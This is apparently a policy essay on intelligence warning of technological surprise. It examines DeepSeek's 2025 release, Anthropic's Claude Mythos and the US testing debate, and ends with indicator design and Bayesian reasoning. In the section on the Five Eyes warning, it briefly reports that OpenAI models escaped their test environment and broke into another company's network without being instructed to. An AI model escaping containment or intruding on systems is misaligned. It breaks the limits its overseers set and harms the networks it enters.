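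Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that most AI researchers were not shocked, and that policymakers were surprised because they seldom talked to researchers in universities and industry who had a more accurate picture. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor, likewise wrote in the Taipei Times that Chinese progress was well known to researchers and even to the interested public. The July 2024 newspaper headline supports Ferguson because it predates the event, but the sources that Langan Riekhof and Lin cite for what researchers and public data had shown date from February and March 2025, after the outcome was known. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute has also claimed to have anticipated DeepSeek, citing its research-tracking data.

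Other accounts contradict them. The Cipher Brief reports that many of America's leading AI developers were surprised too, and Froman writes that the chatbot stunned many researchers. Perhaps the specialists knew that Chinese models were getting good but did not expect one this good to be this cheap. If so, more meetings with researchers would have corrected officials' view of Chinese talent but might not have prepared them for the low price that frightened investors.

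A third group thought the reaction was the mistake. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that R1 differed from Sputnik. The Soviet satellite owed little to American technology, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips and shared research. A first launch also happens only once, while AI companies repeatedly overtake each other. Atalan thought the real change was in efficiency, and expected cheaper training to attract more users and so raise demand for chips in the long run. Nvidia's shares regained about 9 percent the day after their fall. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" but also "very much a positive development", because companies might get the same results for less money.

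Langan Riekhof and Lin use DeepSeek as their model case of strategic technological surprise, but it fits awkwardly with their own definition, which requires a development to force a major response. In the first weeks, the US government did little more than discuss tighter chip controls.

Atalan argues persuasively that the panic was exaggerated, but that does not excuse the lack of warning. A useful report in December 2024 would have told officials that a good, cheap Chinese model had arrived. It would also have explained which costs the $5.6 million figure left out and where the chips came from. Officials who had read it would have been better placed to calm people on 27 January.

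Nobody outside government can say whether an intelligence report on DeepSeek existed. The agencies may have overlooked the company, specialists may have written an assessment that never left their office, or someone may have briefed senior officials who were occupied with other matters that winter. More analysts would help if the agencies overlooked DeepSeek, but not if senior officials were briefed and had other priorities. Historians could answer the same question about Sputnik only after the CIA declassified its estimates decades later.

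Answering some questions about DeepSeek itself also requires secret sources. Three other Chinese laboratories announced strong models around the same time as R1, and Atalan thought the government had probably coordinated the releases. Mok thought it unlikely that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise. Both can be true, but neither had evidence from inside the Chinese government.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

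On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* reports the company's statement that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic's engineers had not set out to give the model this ability. The company held back a general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software first.

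Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). But in a June letter, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at such tasks but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. By then, other companies had also had two months to catch up.

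An Anthropic official confirmed to The Hill that the company had briefed senior people across the US government on Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities before releasing the model to anyone outside the company (*Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert*, 2026). The article doesn't date the briefings, but it reports that the White House stepped up its response within days of being told. Dean Ball, co-author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the newspaper that "the administration was not prepared to deal with this". Ball had no obvious reason to exaggerate the administration's failings, since he had helped write its AI policy.

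Ball also explained that some officials had predicted in the summer of 2025 that AI development would level off, and were now realising that it had not. But at the end of 2025, before Mythos, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio had publicly observed that advanced models were beginning to find large numbers of unknown software flaws. An official who took that seriously had at least three months to ask every leading American developer what its next model could do.

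Sen. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, recalled in his office's *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) that a 2023 order by President Biden had included testing before release, and that Trump rescinded it on his first day. Warner's committee also put a provision for NSA testing into three successive intelligence bills, and he blames Trump's allies for rejecting it in 2024 and 2025. Warner promoted the idea himself, so he has an interest in this account.

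Asking Anthropic would have worked only at the right moment, though. If the hacking ability emerged without anyone aiming for it, Anthropic may not have known about it until it tested the finished model. In that case, a government that asked only once, in mid-2025, would have learned nothing useful even from an honest answer.

### The response in Washington and the Five Eyes warning

By early May the White House was considering a federal review of powerful models before release, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Conway Daily Sun (2026). On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to voluntarily submit models for security testing up to 30 days before release.

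Ten days later the government took a much harsher step, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version for the public. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department allowed some trusted partners back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. These dates come from a letter by five Democratic senators, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The senators accepted that the concern might have been real but complained that outsiders could not tell what standard the department had applied.

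On 22 June, while both models were still off, six cybersecurity chiefs from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they predicted that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They told business leaders to repair known flaws faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, limit access to their systems and rehearse for break-ins.

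This has most of what a warning needs, because the officials identified who should act, how long they had and what they should do. They did not name a model, give a probability or list signs that the danger was getting closer. They also conceded that their recommended actions "are not new", so a company that had ignored the same advice for years learned mainly that it was now urgent.

The statement came eleven weeks too late to warn of Mythos. It was more useful as a warning about what would follow, since other developers were catching up. Goldstein had reported in April that OpenAI was about six months behind. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. This suggests that the agencies' timescale was right, though one incident does not prove it.

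### Senator Warner's case for mandatory testing

Warner argued from his years of overseeing the intelligence agencies that the worst national security failures tend to happen because the government sees a danger coming and does nothing until a crisis strikes (speech quoted in Axios, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). He compared testing AI before release to the safety standards for drugs and cars. *Warner unveils AI legislative package* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he also cited the OpenAI incident and said the country could not rely on "the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs".

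At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*, 2026). In a test that Anthropic and intelligence agencies ran together, the model identified certain weaknesses within hours, which does not mean it exploited them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Even this account supports testing, because the government learned of weaknesses in its own systems by trying the model on them.

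Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act, is milder than the comparison with drugs suggests. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out its terms:

- A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market.
- The bill would cover models by what they can do, or could do after modification, and sets no threshold for computing power.
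- The NSA would share guidance, but the developer would not need approval and would not have to fix anything.
- A developer that refused access could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without that guidance.

Unlike a drug regulator, which can refuse to approve a medicine, the NSA could not stop a release under this bill, even if it had not finished its tests. The bill would guarantee advance notice, which would help if the government's problem is ignorance, but Warner himself says that governments know about threats and fail to act. The rule also starts late, 21 days before release. OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing, and the NSA might not have had access by then.

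The administration preferred the voluntary approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Warner that Trump's order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety", FedScoop reported. The argument for this approach is that companies already had reasons to cooperate. Anthropic briefed officials and held back Mythos though no law required it to. About two months passed before it released Fable 5 to the public, far longer than the 21 days in Warner's bill, but another company might not do the same.

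On 24 September Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced another testing bill and planned to ask the Senate to pass it without a vote. "Probably won't happen," Warner told reporters (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). By 4 December the debate had moved past advance notice, and Congress had three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One would require a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

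### Foreign and open, domestic and closed

For an American warning office, DeepSeek and Anthropic are almost opposite problems.

| | DeepSeek | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Best sources before release | Technical reports, Chinese press, prices, chip purchases; secret collection for anything unpublished | The company itself |
| Legal position of US agencies | Free to collect intelligence on a foreign company | Tight limits on collection at home, so they depend on cooperation or a law |
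| Lead time | About a month from the V3 report to the market fall; perhaps seven from V2 | Not public for the briefings; at least three months from Bengio's general observation |
| Testing | Anyone can test the model, but only after release | Government can test before release if the company agrees |
| Control after release | None over copies already downloaded | The company can switch the model off within hours |

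Early warning is more valuable for open-weight models because they are harder to control after release. The US House of Representatives barred its staff from using DeepSeek, but by then the American search company Perplexity was running its own copies of the models on servers in the United States and Europe. The developer of a closed model can give governments time to prepare by delaying its release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Officials who expect every company to do this could be surprised by one that releases a similar model immediately, or by the theft of a model's weights.

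The table would look different in London or Canberra, where both companies are foreign. The June order also cut off America's Five Eyes partners, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, whose headline repeats the stronger version of Warner's claim. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. British officials could download DeepSeek's R1 and test it for as long as they liked, but they could study the more dangerous American models only while Anthropic and the US government allowed it.

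## Why intelligence agencies struggle with civilian technology

Much of the evidence about SMIC's chips and DeepSeek's models was public, but it seems to have reached or persuaded few senior officials. For more than twenty years, reviewers of American intelligence have blamed this kind of failure mostly on the agencies' priorities, their secrecy, the law and a shortage of skills.

The best evidence comes from people with access to secret files. For *The China Deep Dive* (2020), staff of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed intelligence officers for hundreds of hours and examined thousands of assessments. A commission on intelligence research created by Congress questioned the agencies' research leaders for its *Report of the National Commission* (2013). Other claims come from advocates of new institutions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes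 a national centre for open-source science intelligence, and The Cipher Brief's article on DeepSeek proposes a centre for techno-economic intelligence. Their accounts of the problem may be right, but a bleak account strengthens the case for a new centre, so their claims need independent support.

### Military priorities

Intelligence agencies mostly collect what their customers, the officials who use intelligence, ask for. Managers rank the requests, and collectors work down the list. Nine of the eighteen U.S. agencies belong to the Defense Department, so military questions get high priority more easily. The House committee found that the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, among others, had "not historically been primary customers". Commerce administers export controls, so it badly needs to know what a company like SMIC can make. But a department that has seldom received useful intelligence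 gets little practice in asking for it, and without requests, civilian technology stays low on the list.

The committee also found a problem with how agencies rank requests, "particularly with respect to decision-makers outside of the Department of Defense", but censors blacked out the words that describe it.

After the attacks of September 2001, terrorism became the top intelligence priority. In 2020 the committee described a "prolonged overweighting" of intelligence resources towards it. The national commission had found in 2013 that agencies made only a "limited effort" to discover what rivals planned in research, especially non-military research. It added that the office responsible for following science worldwide paid too little attention to private industry, where many of the advances were happening. Because two official reviews reached similar conclusions, this is the best documented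 of the causes.

The military priority may still be right. A missed attack can kill thousands of people in a day, whereas DeepSeek mainly cost investors money. Moving collectors and analysts to batteries or chips also takes them off other work. The House committee wanted a large shift of resources, but its list of neglected subjects included pandemics and climate change, which would need some of the same people as technology.

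### Secret sources and open ones

During the Cold War, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated foreign broadcasts for American intelligence, and the government published many of the translations. The service's successor, the Open Source Center, no longer exists. A House intelligence subcommittee reported in *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile* (2020) that the government had "repeatedly reorganized" its open-source work, which raised questions about how much priority the work had.

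CSET says that agencies have consistently marginalised open-source intelligence since the Cold War because they favour their classified work, but it gives no budget figures. The reorganisations are documented, but the motive is CSET's interpretation. It is plausible, because officials may value an intercepted conversation, which no newspaper could give them, more than a translated company report that an assistant could apparently have found.

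CSET also contrasts the United States with China, which it says employs more than 60,000 people to monitor and exploit foreign science. That number is a poor target for Washington because China built its system when it was behind and had a lot to copy, whereas a warning office does not need to copy anything.

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to spend heavily on collecting secrets. Anyone can read a patent, but few organisations can recruit an engineer inside a closed laboratory. Monitoring of public sources also missed China's lithography prototype. The National Research Council committee, which relied mostly on open sources in 2005, accepted that older methods of detecting hidden advances would stay important.

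However, secrecy makes intelligence harder to share. Agencies restrict material from each sensitive source to a list of approved readers, a practice called compartmentation. The House committee found that this limited decision makers' ability to form a common understanding of China's intentions and likely behaviour. By contrast, an official can forward an open-source report to anyone, including the company it concerns.

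### Net assessment and the law

Technology warnings often need a net assessment, which compares one's own capabilities with a rival's. Suppose the Commerce Secretary learns that a Chinese laboratory has 10,000 advanced chips. Whether that is alarming depends on how many chips an American laboratory needs for a similar model.

CSET says that the agencies' "Title 50 authorities" inhibit both such comparisons and the sharing of information inside and outside government. Title 50 is the part of the US Code that contains most intelligence law. CSET does not identify a provision that forbids net assessment.

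There is better evidence that intelligence agencies have a custom of not comparing American and foreign capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that National Intelligence Estimates cover foreign developments and do not directly compare the two. There have been exceptions, such as Bissell's 1954 note on satellites, written inside the CIA, which judged the two sides about equal. The Cipher Brief urges the Director of National Intelligence to order regular net assessments of technology and does not suggest that Congress must change the law first.

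The law probably has an indirect effect. It tasks the agencies with understanding foreigners and restricts what they may gather about Americans, so they often lack the information they need to compare foreign technology with American technology. A director can change a custom quickly, so it matters whether the obstacle is law or custom.

The custom also serves a purpose. An agency that routinely assessed American companies would have to keep files on them, and would often be assessing the president's industrial policy as well.

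### Calls to American companies

According to one opinion article in The Cipher Brief, intelligence experts must clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before they contact people in American industry, because the agencies treat the contact as "foreign intelligence collection". An analyst who wants to ask a chip designer whether a Chinese claim is credible may therefore need permission first. The article calls many of these constraints self-imposed.

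Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence since 1981, forbids agencies such as the CIA to gather foreign intelligence inside the United States in order to learn about Americans' domestic activities. It treats most companies incorporated in the United States as Americans. Agencies may collect information with the consent of the person concerned, so the order does not forbid calling a willing expert about a Chinese product. But someone has to decide whether each call is allowed, and it is safer for that person to be cautious.

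Agencies face other obstacles even when they have permission. The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) found that security rules prevent agencies from sharing many of their real concerns with possible partners. An engineer who doesn't know why an analyst is asking may answer the wrong question. The panel also noted that where private companies lead, the government has no better access to products than adversaries and ordinary customers do. Officials got better access to Mythos because Anthropic chose to give it to them.

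The restrictions protect citizens from agencies that have secret powers and little public scrutiny, and they also protect competing companies. An officer who visits several AI companies could accidentally reveal one firm's plans to another, and a company could use its meetings to persuade the government that a rival's product is dangerous. The Cipher Brief concedes that the rules were "perhaps justified" when talking to industry was worth less, and argues that they should now be looser. But the case for loosening them also depends on the risks to privacy and competition, which have not obviously fallen.

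Agencies can do a lot within the existing rules. When the National Research Council began its 2005 study, its staff assumed much of the work would be highly classified, but the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency asked for most of it to be unclassified so that scientists outside government could take part.

### Too few people with the right skills

In 2024 Casey Blackburn, a former CIA analyst, led a new office for economic security and emerging technology under the Director of National Intelligence. "Business acumen, we're very short on that," he told a conference (The Washington Times, 2024). Beth Sanner, who had spent decades in intelligence, said at the same event that the agencies had nobody who understood mergers and acquisitions. She recalled turning down an employee's request to take a graduate business degree at an Ivy League university because she knew the private sector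 would lure the employee away afterwards.

The agencies are short of people because they lose those they train and struggle to hire replacements in mid-career. Applicants generally need US citizenship and a security clearance. The National Academies panel noted that William Burns, then director of the CIA, acknowledged in 2021 that the long hiring process often put candidates off. Blackburn, who was building an office, had a reason to stress the gap, but Sanner had already left government, and both were describing a weakness in their own profession.

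Experts on China can also be harder to clear, because people who have lived there are more likely to have friends or relatives there, and investigators treat close foreign contacts as a possible risk. The House committee made a finding about clearance policies and people "with substantive expertise on China", but the middle of that finding is redacted too.

The public evidence on language skills is thinner. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer at the software company Datenna, told The Washington Times that users of its database on Chinese organisations need not know "a single word in Mandarin". That may be true for finding out who owns a company, but it is less likely to be true for judging whether an official article describes a real achievement. The House committee advised analysts neither to accept Chinese state media uncritically nor to dismiss it automatically, and to study what the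 Communist Party amplifies or suppresses. Following that advice requires knowledge of China as well as a translation.

A 2009 National Academies symposium noted that agencies also needed to combine scientific analysis with regional expertise. Assessing DeepSeek required both, because someone who understands chips may miss the significance of a city's subsidy scheme, and a specialist in Chinese politics may not see why a training technique matters.

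### Mistakes in reasoning

Well-qualified physicists and engineers produced the CIA's forecasts of the Soviet bomb, so better staffing would not have prevented the mirror-imaging in them. The National Research Council described a modern form of the same mistake. Because the United States assumed that it led the world in technology, its analysts looked for signs that others were trying to "catch up" or were using known technologies in new ways. Analysts who look only for these signs will miss a rival that has taken a different technical approach or is already ahead.

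Analysts can also assume that a rival shares their values. The House committee recalled that in the 1990s and 2000s Western observers expected China to become freer as it grew richer, and some saw village elections as an early sign of this. Policymakers, academics and businesses largely shared that belief, so it is hard to say how much intelligence analysts were to blame. The National Research Council warned more narrowly that rivals may develop technologies, particularly in biology, that Americans would rule out on ethical grounds.

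Mirror-imaging is hard to correct. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that even analysts who play a competitor in an exercise tend to act as they themselves would unless they know the competitor's culture in detail.

Officials who lack technical staff may also adopt the leading companies' view of how technology advances. SOIF, a British foresight organisation, attributes the DeepSeek surprise to Silicon Valley's sense of exceptionalism and a belief that new AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. It suspects that venture capitalists encouraged the belief. This is commentary after the event, but the mechanism is credible because leading companies know the most about how they made their own advances, and those that raise billions of dollars benefit when others believe that success requires that much money.

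University experts are biased in favour of their own fields. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2025) reports that the faculty interviewed, from ten fields, were all broadly optimistic about the value of work in their field, presumably because people who weren't had left. The review also describes a "frontier bias", a tendency to attend to the newest inventions and overlook older ones. Its editors saw this bias in their own audience, who mostly requested briefings on the newest technologies. But older technologies can still matter. The AK-47, a deliberately simple rifle, has armed insurgents around the world, and some 75 million are in use.

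Nearly all the reformers recommend more contact with industry and universities. This would improve officials' technical knowledge but could also make them more dependent on the leading firms' view of what is possible. It would help if the contacts included smaller firms, foreign researchers and people who think the leading firms are wrong.

The last common mistake is to assume that a shortage sets a limit on what a rival can do. A shortage makes one approach more expensive, which makes others worth trying. DeepSeek and SMIC both found other approaches when they could not buy the best equipment. Under American sanctions, Russia has used chips designed for homes and businesses to control weapons, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

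An analyst would do better to estimate how much the shortage delays the rival, raises its costs and reduces quality than to ask whether it makes the technology impossible. Some constraints do hold for years, though. China still had no commercial EUV machine in late 2026, and an analyst who assumed that rivals would soon overcome every obstacle would raise many false alarms.

### The same complaints since 2005

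The table compares the 2005 diagnosis with later ones.

| Problem | National Research Council, 2005 | Complaints from 2020 to 2026 | Evidence for the later complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military focus | Accepted it, since the client was a defence agency | House committee: civilian departments need more intelligence | Strong; staff read secret assessments |
| Contact with outside experts | Wanted lasting ties with industry and universities | National Academies: secrecy and culture discourage partners | Good; extensive interviews |
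| Approval for domestic calls | Not among its findings | The Cipher Brief: hurdles are onerous | The rules exist; the burden is asserted |
| Open sources | Wanted systematic tracking of global markets | House subcommittee: under-appreciated and often reorganised | Good on reorganisation, weaker on motive |
| Net assessment | Not among its findings | CSET: legal authorities inhibit it | The custom is documented; the legal bar is asserted |
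| Business skills | Not among its findings | The Washington Times: officials describe a severe shortage | Insiders' testimony, without staffing figures |
| Assumed American lead | Criticised it | Langan Riekhof and Lin: outsiders put too much faith in better hardware | Argued from cases after the event |

The reviewers read each other's reports, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The House subcommittee summarised earlier recommendations in an appendix, and the 2022 National Academies panel took its definition of scientific intelligence from the 2013 commission. The 2005 committee held only three two-day meetings, and one of its proposed remedies was a standing committee run by its own parent body. Still, the official reviewers could question the agencies directly, so they did not have to rely on one another.

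The problems lasted even though people at the top knew about them. Two members of the 2013 commission later had the power to act on its advice. Dan Coats became Director of National Intelligence in 2017, and Mark Warner became vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The commission had expected the agencies to create, within a year, a unit for scientific intelligence that used more open sources and recruited people with business expertise. Eleven years later, Blackburn still described a shortage of people with that expertise.

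Intelligence agencies struggle partly because urgent work displaces long-term work. The National Academies panel found that even well-funded agency science programmes favour projects with short-term or medium-term uses. The committee that coordinates the agencies' research and the group that coordinates analysis of rivals' science might correct this, but the House subcommittee thought that neither had enough authority or resources. It also blamed Congress, which ties funding to annual budgets, punishes failed projects and has no office to keep technology spending consistent across its own committees.

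An official who relaxes a rule will also have to answer for any leak or abuse that follows, but nobody investigates when a rule discourages an analyst from making a telephone call. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that inquiries into failed warnings let policymakers avoid questions about their own inaction. Many of the rules, however, still serve their original purpose. The House subcommittee, which wanted faster innovation, accepted that the layers of review had usually developed "for sound reasons".

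Critics may also underestimate how much has changed, because agencies can rarely publicise a good warning without exposing a source, while a failure to warn, as with DeepSeek, makes the front page. The House committee's staff could see secret successes and still concluded in 2020 that the agencies had not adapted enough to China. But they reached that conclusion before Blackburn's office existed, so it cannot show whether the agencies have improved since.

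## Choosing what to watch and weighing the signs

Even an agency with more business experts and fewer restrictions could follow only a small fraction of the world's technologies. It would have to choose which ones to watch, decide in advance what would count as evidence, and judge how much each piece of evidence should change its estimate.

### The 2005 assessment method

The National Research Council committee that advised the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2005 proposed a six-step method. The right-hand column below illustrates it with consumer drones.

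| Step | Question | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | What does the military say it must be able to do? | Protect its troops |
| Focus | Which American capabilities matter most to military preeminence if someone threatens them? | Control of the air above a battlefield |
| Identify | Which technologies could an adversary use against that capability, and what signs would show it? | Camera drones; bulk orders, workshops making grenade releases |
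| Assess | How accessible, mature and consequential is each technology? | Anyone can buy one; armed groups are testing them; losses could be heavy |
| Prioritise | How much effort does each technology deserve? | A lot, because drones are cheap and hard to stop |
| Task | What should collectors look for? | Orders of more than 100 drones by armed groups |

Accessibility has three levels. Level 1 covers goods that anyone can buy online and use with little skill. Level 2 requires investing up to a few hundred thousand dollars, and Level 3 requires millions or billions. The committee thought that usually only states could reach Level 3. That no longer holds in AI, where private companies such as DeepSeek and Anthropic spend at that level.

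The committee borrowed the agency's weather-forecasting terms to describe maturity. At the "Futures" stage, analysts have imagined a threat but seen no sign of it, so they draw up a forecast and a list of things to look for. At the "Watch" stage, they monitor publications for breakthroughs. "Warning" means the signs point to a working prototype, and "Alert" means a known adversary has a usable capability. Only Warning and Alert call for immediate attention from military leaders. Consequence ranges from a nuisance to the loss of a critical capability.

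The committee liked this scale because it avoids predicted dates, which the committee called "almost invariably inaccurate". But an official deciding whether to start a five-year programme needs some idea of the date. The scale can also reach Warning too late. The first proof of a working Soviet bomb was the test of August 1949, so an office that waited for a prototype would have given no lead time. The calcium shipments of 1946 would have counted as Watch at most, a level that did not require any general's attention.

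The committee left the last two steps, prioritising and tasking, for later studies with the agency. It also devised the method while writing the assessments that were supposed to test it, and admitted that its approach was not entirely consistent. The method is therefore a sensible checklist that has not been properly tested.

### Starting from technologies or from assumptions

Experts who are asked which technologies to watch tend to name their own. The National Research Council committee cited a magazine survey in which more than 225 readers picked the technologies they expected to grow fastest. Nearly 60 percent had some involvement in the ones they picked. Fuel cells were in the top three, though the panel the CIA sponsored in 2001 had put them in its bottom tier. The committee's own members, short of time, also tended to assess technologies they personally knew.

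Governments can instead start from their own plans. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for doing this that the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions about the future on which a plan depends, and keep those whose failure would force a significant change to it. They then identify which of these could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show it weakening. They also choose actions to protect the assumption (shaping) and to prepare for its failure (hedging).

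People find it hard to see their own assumptions. RAND's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making. For the Army, Dewar and colleagues identified 23 stated and unstated assumptions behind a new operational concept. To find out what might make these assumptions fail, they asked 16 RAND experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's role in it. Their questions showed what they thought might change, such as whether the United Nations had acquired enough military power to enforce its decisions.

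A list of technologies to watch can miss the event that matters, such as a political change. In the 1980s the oil company Shell was considering a huge offshore gas platform that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement that limited the Soviet share of the market to 35 percent. Shell's planners therefore watched for a political thaw, and Mikhail Gorbachev was on their list of leaders who might bring one about. The story comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner who took part in the work, and he may have chosen to tell it because it was a success.

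In the DeepSeek case, the assumption to write down was that a country without the most advanced chips could not build a competitive AI model. That assumption could fail if a company bought chips through a loophole, wrote more efficient software, learned from a rival's model or got good chips from a domestic factory. Each route leaves different signs, and an analyst who had listed all four would have had a reason to read about DeepSeek's software.

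Starting from assumptions can also miss discoveries that matter even though no existing plan depends on them. For example, no defence plan in 1982 rested on the belief that only things with DNA or RNA could infect people. Officials may also resist writing down an assumption if its failure would embarrass them. The 2005 method falls between the two approaches. It starts from American capabilities but considers only military ones, none of which a cheap foreign chatbot threatens directly. A warning office would probably do best to choose most of its targets from the assumptions behind government plans and keep some analysts on a broad search with no fixed target.

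### Strategic latency and the advice to follow people

Davis and colleagues at Livermore use the term strategic latency for a technology's dormant potential to shift the balance of power. In their account, a technology is harmless until someone plans to use it for a specific purpose. Such a plan needs doctrine, command arrangements and supporting systems, and these may be easier to detect than the technology.

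They sum up their advice to study entrepreneurs and investors as "follow the people". Laboratories produce far more ideas than any agency can track, but most go undeveloped unless an investor takes them up. The business experts on their panel thought scientific talent was easy to hire ("smart grows on trees", one said). They thought it was rare to find someone with a clear and ruthless vision who could bring together the money, skills and partners.

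This advice would have helped with DeepSeek, whose founder had made his ambitions public, but less with Claude Mythos, whose skill at hacking was unplanned. An analyst would have learned little about that skill by studying the intentions of Anthropic's leaders, but might have learned of it by regularly asking for the company's test results.

There are also reasons to discount the panel's view. Its members included investors and consultants, who may overrate the importance of their own professions, and it recommended that the government hire advisers from venture capital. People remember the determination of successful founders, but many determined founders fail. The panel's biotechnology expert also said that small teams with ordinary equipment could now do work that has military uses and that outsiders would struggle to detect. Following people is a good way to choose which companies to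 examine, but analysts still need technical signs to judge how far each company has progressed.

### How to write an indicator

*Watchman for All Seasons*, an article on the CIA's website, describes how a warning analyst checks scraps of information against a list of indicators, often going back to items that everyone else has stopped reading. How well this works depends on the list. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), training slides for analysts, defines an indicator as a set of observable facts that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the suspected thing were happening.

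"The company is becoming more ambitious" fails that standard, because two analysts could look at the same company and disagree. A usable version would be: "By 30 June 2027 the company will have hired at least five people who have led the training of a frontier model." This has four qualities that any indicator needs:

- It is observable. A collector who knows nothing about AI could check it against names and job histories.
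- It has a date, so the absence of the sign is also evidence once the date has passed.
- It is hard to fake, because real people have to change jobs.
- It is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Analysts most often neglect the last of these. Pherson Associates recommend testing it with a grid that has rival scenarios across the top and indicators down the side. The analyst rates how likely each indicator is under each scenario. For an obscure AI developer, the scenarios might be that it is close to the frontier, that it is copying other companies' models, or that it mainly wants investors' money. "It announces a breakthrough" is likely under all three, so the analyst should discard that indicator.

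The list below applies to the hypothesis that an obscure developer is within six months of the frontier, meaning its model is as good as the best public model of six months earlier. The thresholds are illustrative and untested.

| Subject | Indicator, due by 30 June 2027 | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | It hires at least five people who have led the training of a frontier model | A rich company wants them for a different product |
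| Chips | Two separate sources report that it controls at least 10,000 advanced chips | It rents them to others or uses them for financial trading |
| Papers | It publishes a new training method, and an outside team gets similar results | It has good ideas but cannot afford a large model |
| Releases | Its model matches the best one of a year earlier on test questions it cannot have seen | It trained on a rival's outputs |
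| Spending | Accounts or contracts show at least $100 million for computing in a year | It is building data centres for customers |

The list should also include signs that count against the hypothesis, such as senior engineers leaving or a model doing much worse on unseen questions than on public ones. Dewar and colleagues call these countervailing instances and say analysts must judge how many signs in either direction would settle the matter.

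DeepSeek would have met the chip indicator years before it released its R1 model, and its V3 model would probably have met the release indicator in December 2024. The $5.6 million it reported for training V3 would not have met the spending indicator, though its total spending was certainly higher. These results don't validate the list, because it was written with knowledge of what DeepSeek had done.

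### What two signs add up to

The inputs in this example are illustrative. The prior, or starting estimate, is that 5 percent of developers like this one are within six months of the frontier. The chip sign appears for 60 percent of developers that are this close and 15 percent of those that are not, so it is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. The staff sign appears for 60 percent and 20 percent respectively, so it is three times as likely. Among 2,000 such developers, these inputs give the following numbers.

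| | Close to the frontier | Not close | Share that is close |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Chip sign appears | 60 | 285 | 17% |
| Staff sign appears too | 36 | 57 | 39% |

Using odds is quicker. A 5 percent probability is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by four for the first sign and by three for the second gives odds of 12 to 19, which is a probability of 12/31, or about 39 percent. Two fairly strong signs have raised the probability nearly eightfold, but the hypothesis is still more likely to be false than true.

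If the chip sign has not appeared by June, 40 of the 100 close developers and 1,615 of the others remain, so the probability that a developer is close falls from 5 percent to about 2.4 percent. This calculation holds only if analysts would have seen the chips had they been there.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within each group, meaning that developers with the chips are just as likely to have hired the staff as those without them. That is doubtful, because a single large investment pays for both. Suppose that, among developers with the chips, the staff sign appears for 45 of the 60 that are close and about 143 of the 285 that are not. The staff sign is then only 1.5 times as likely for a close developer as for one that is not, and the probability that a developer showing both signs is close drops from 39 to 24 percent.

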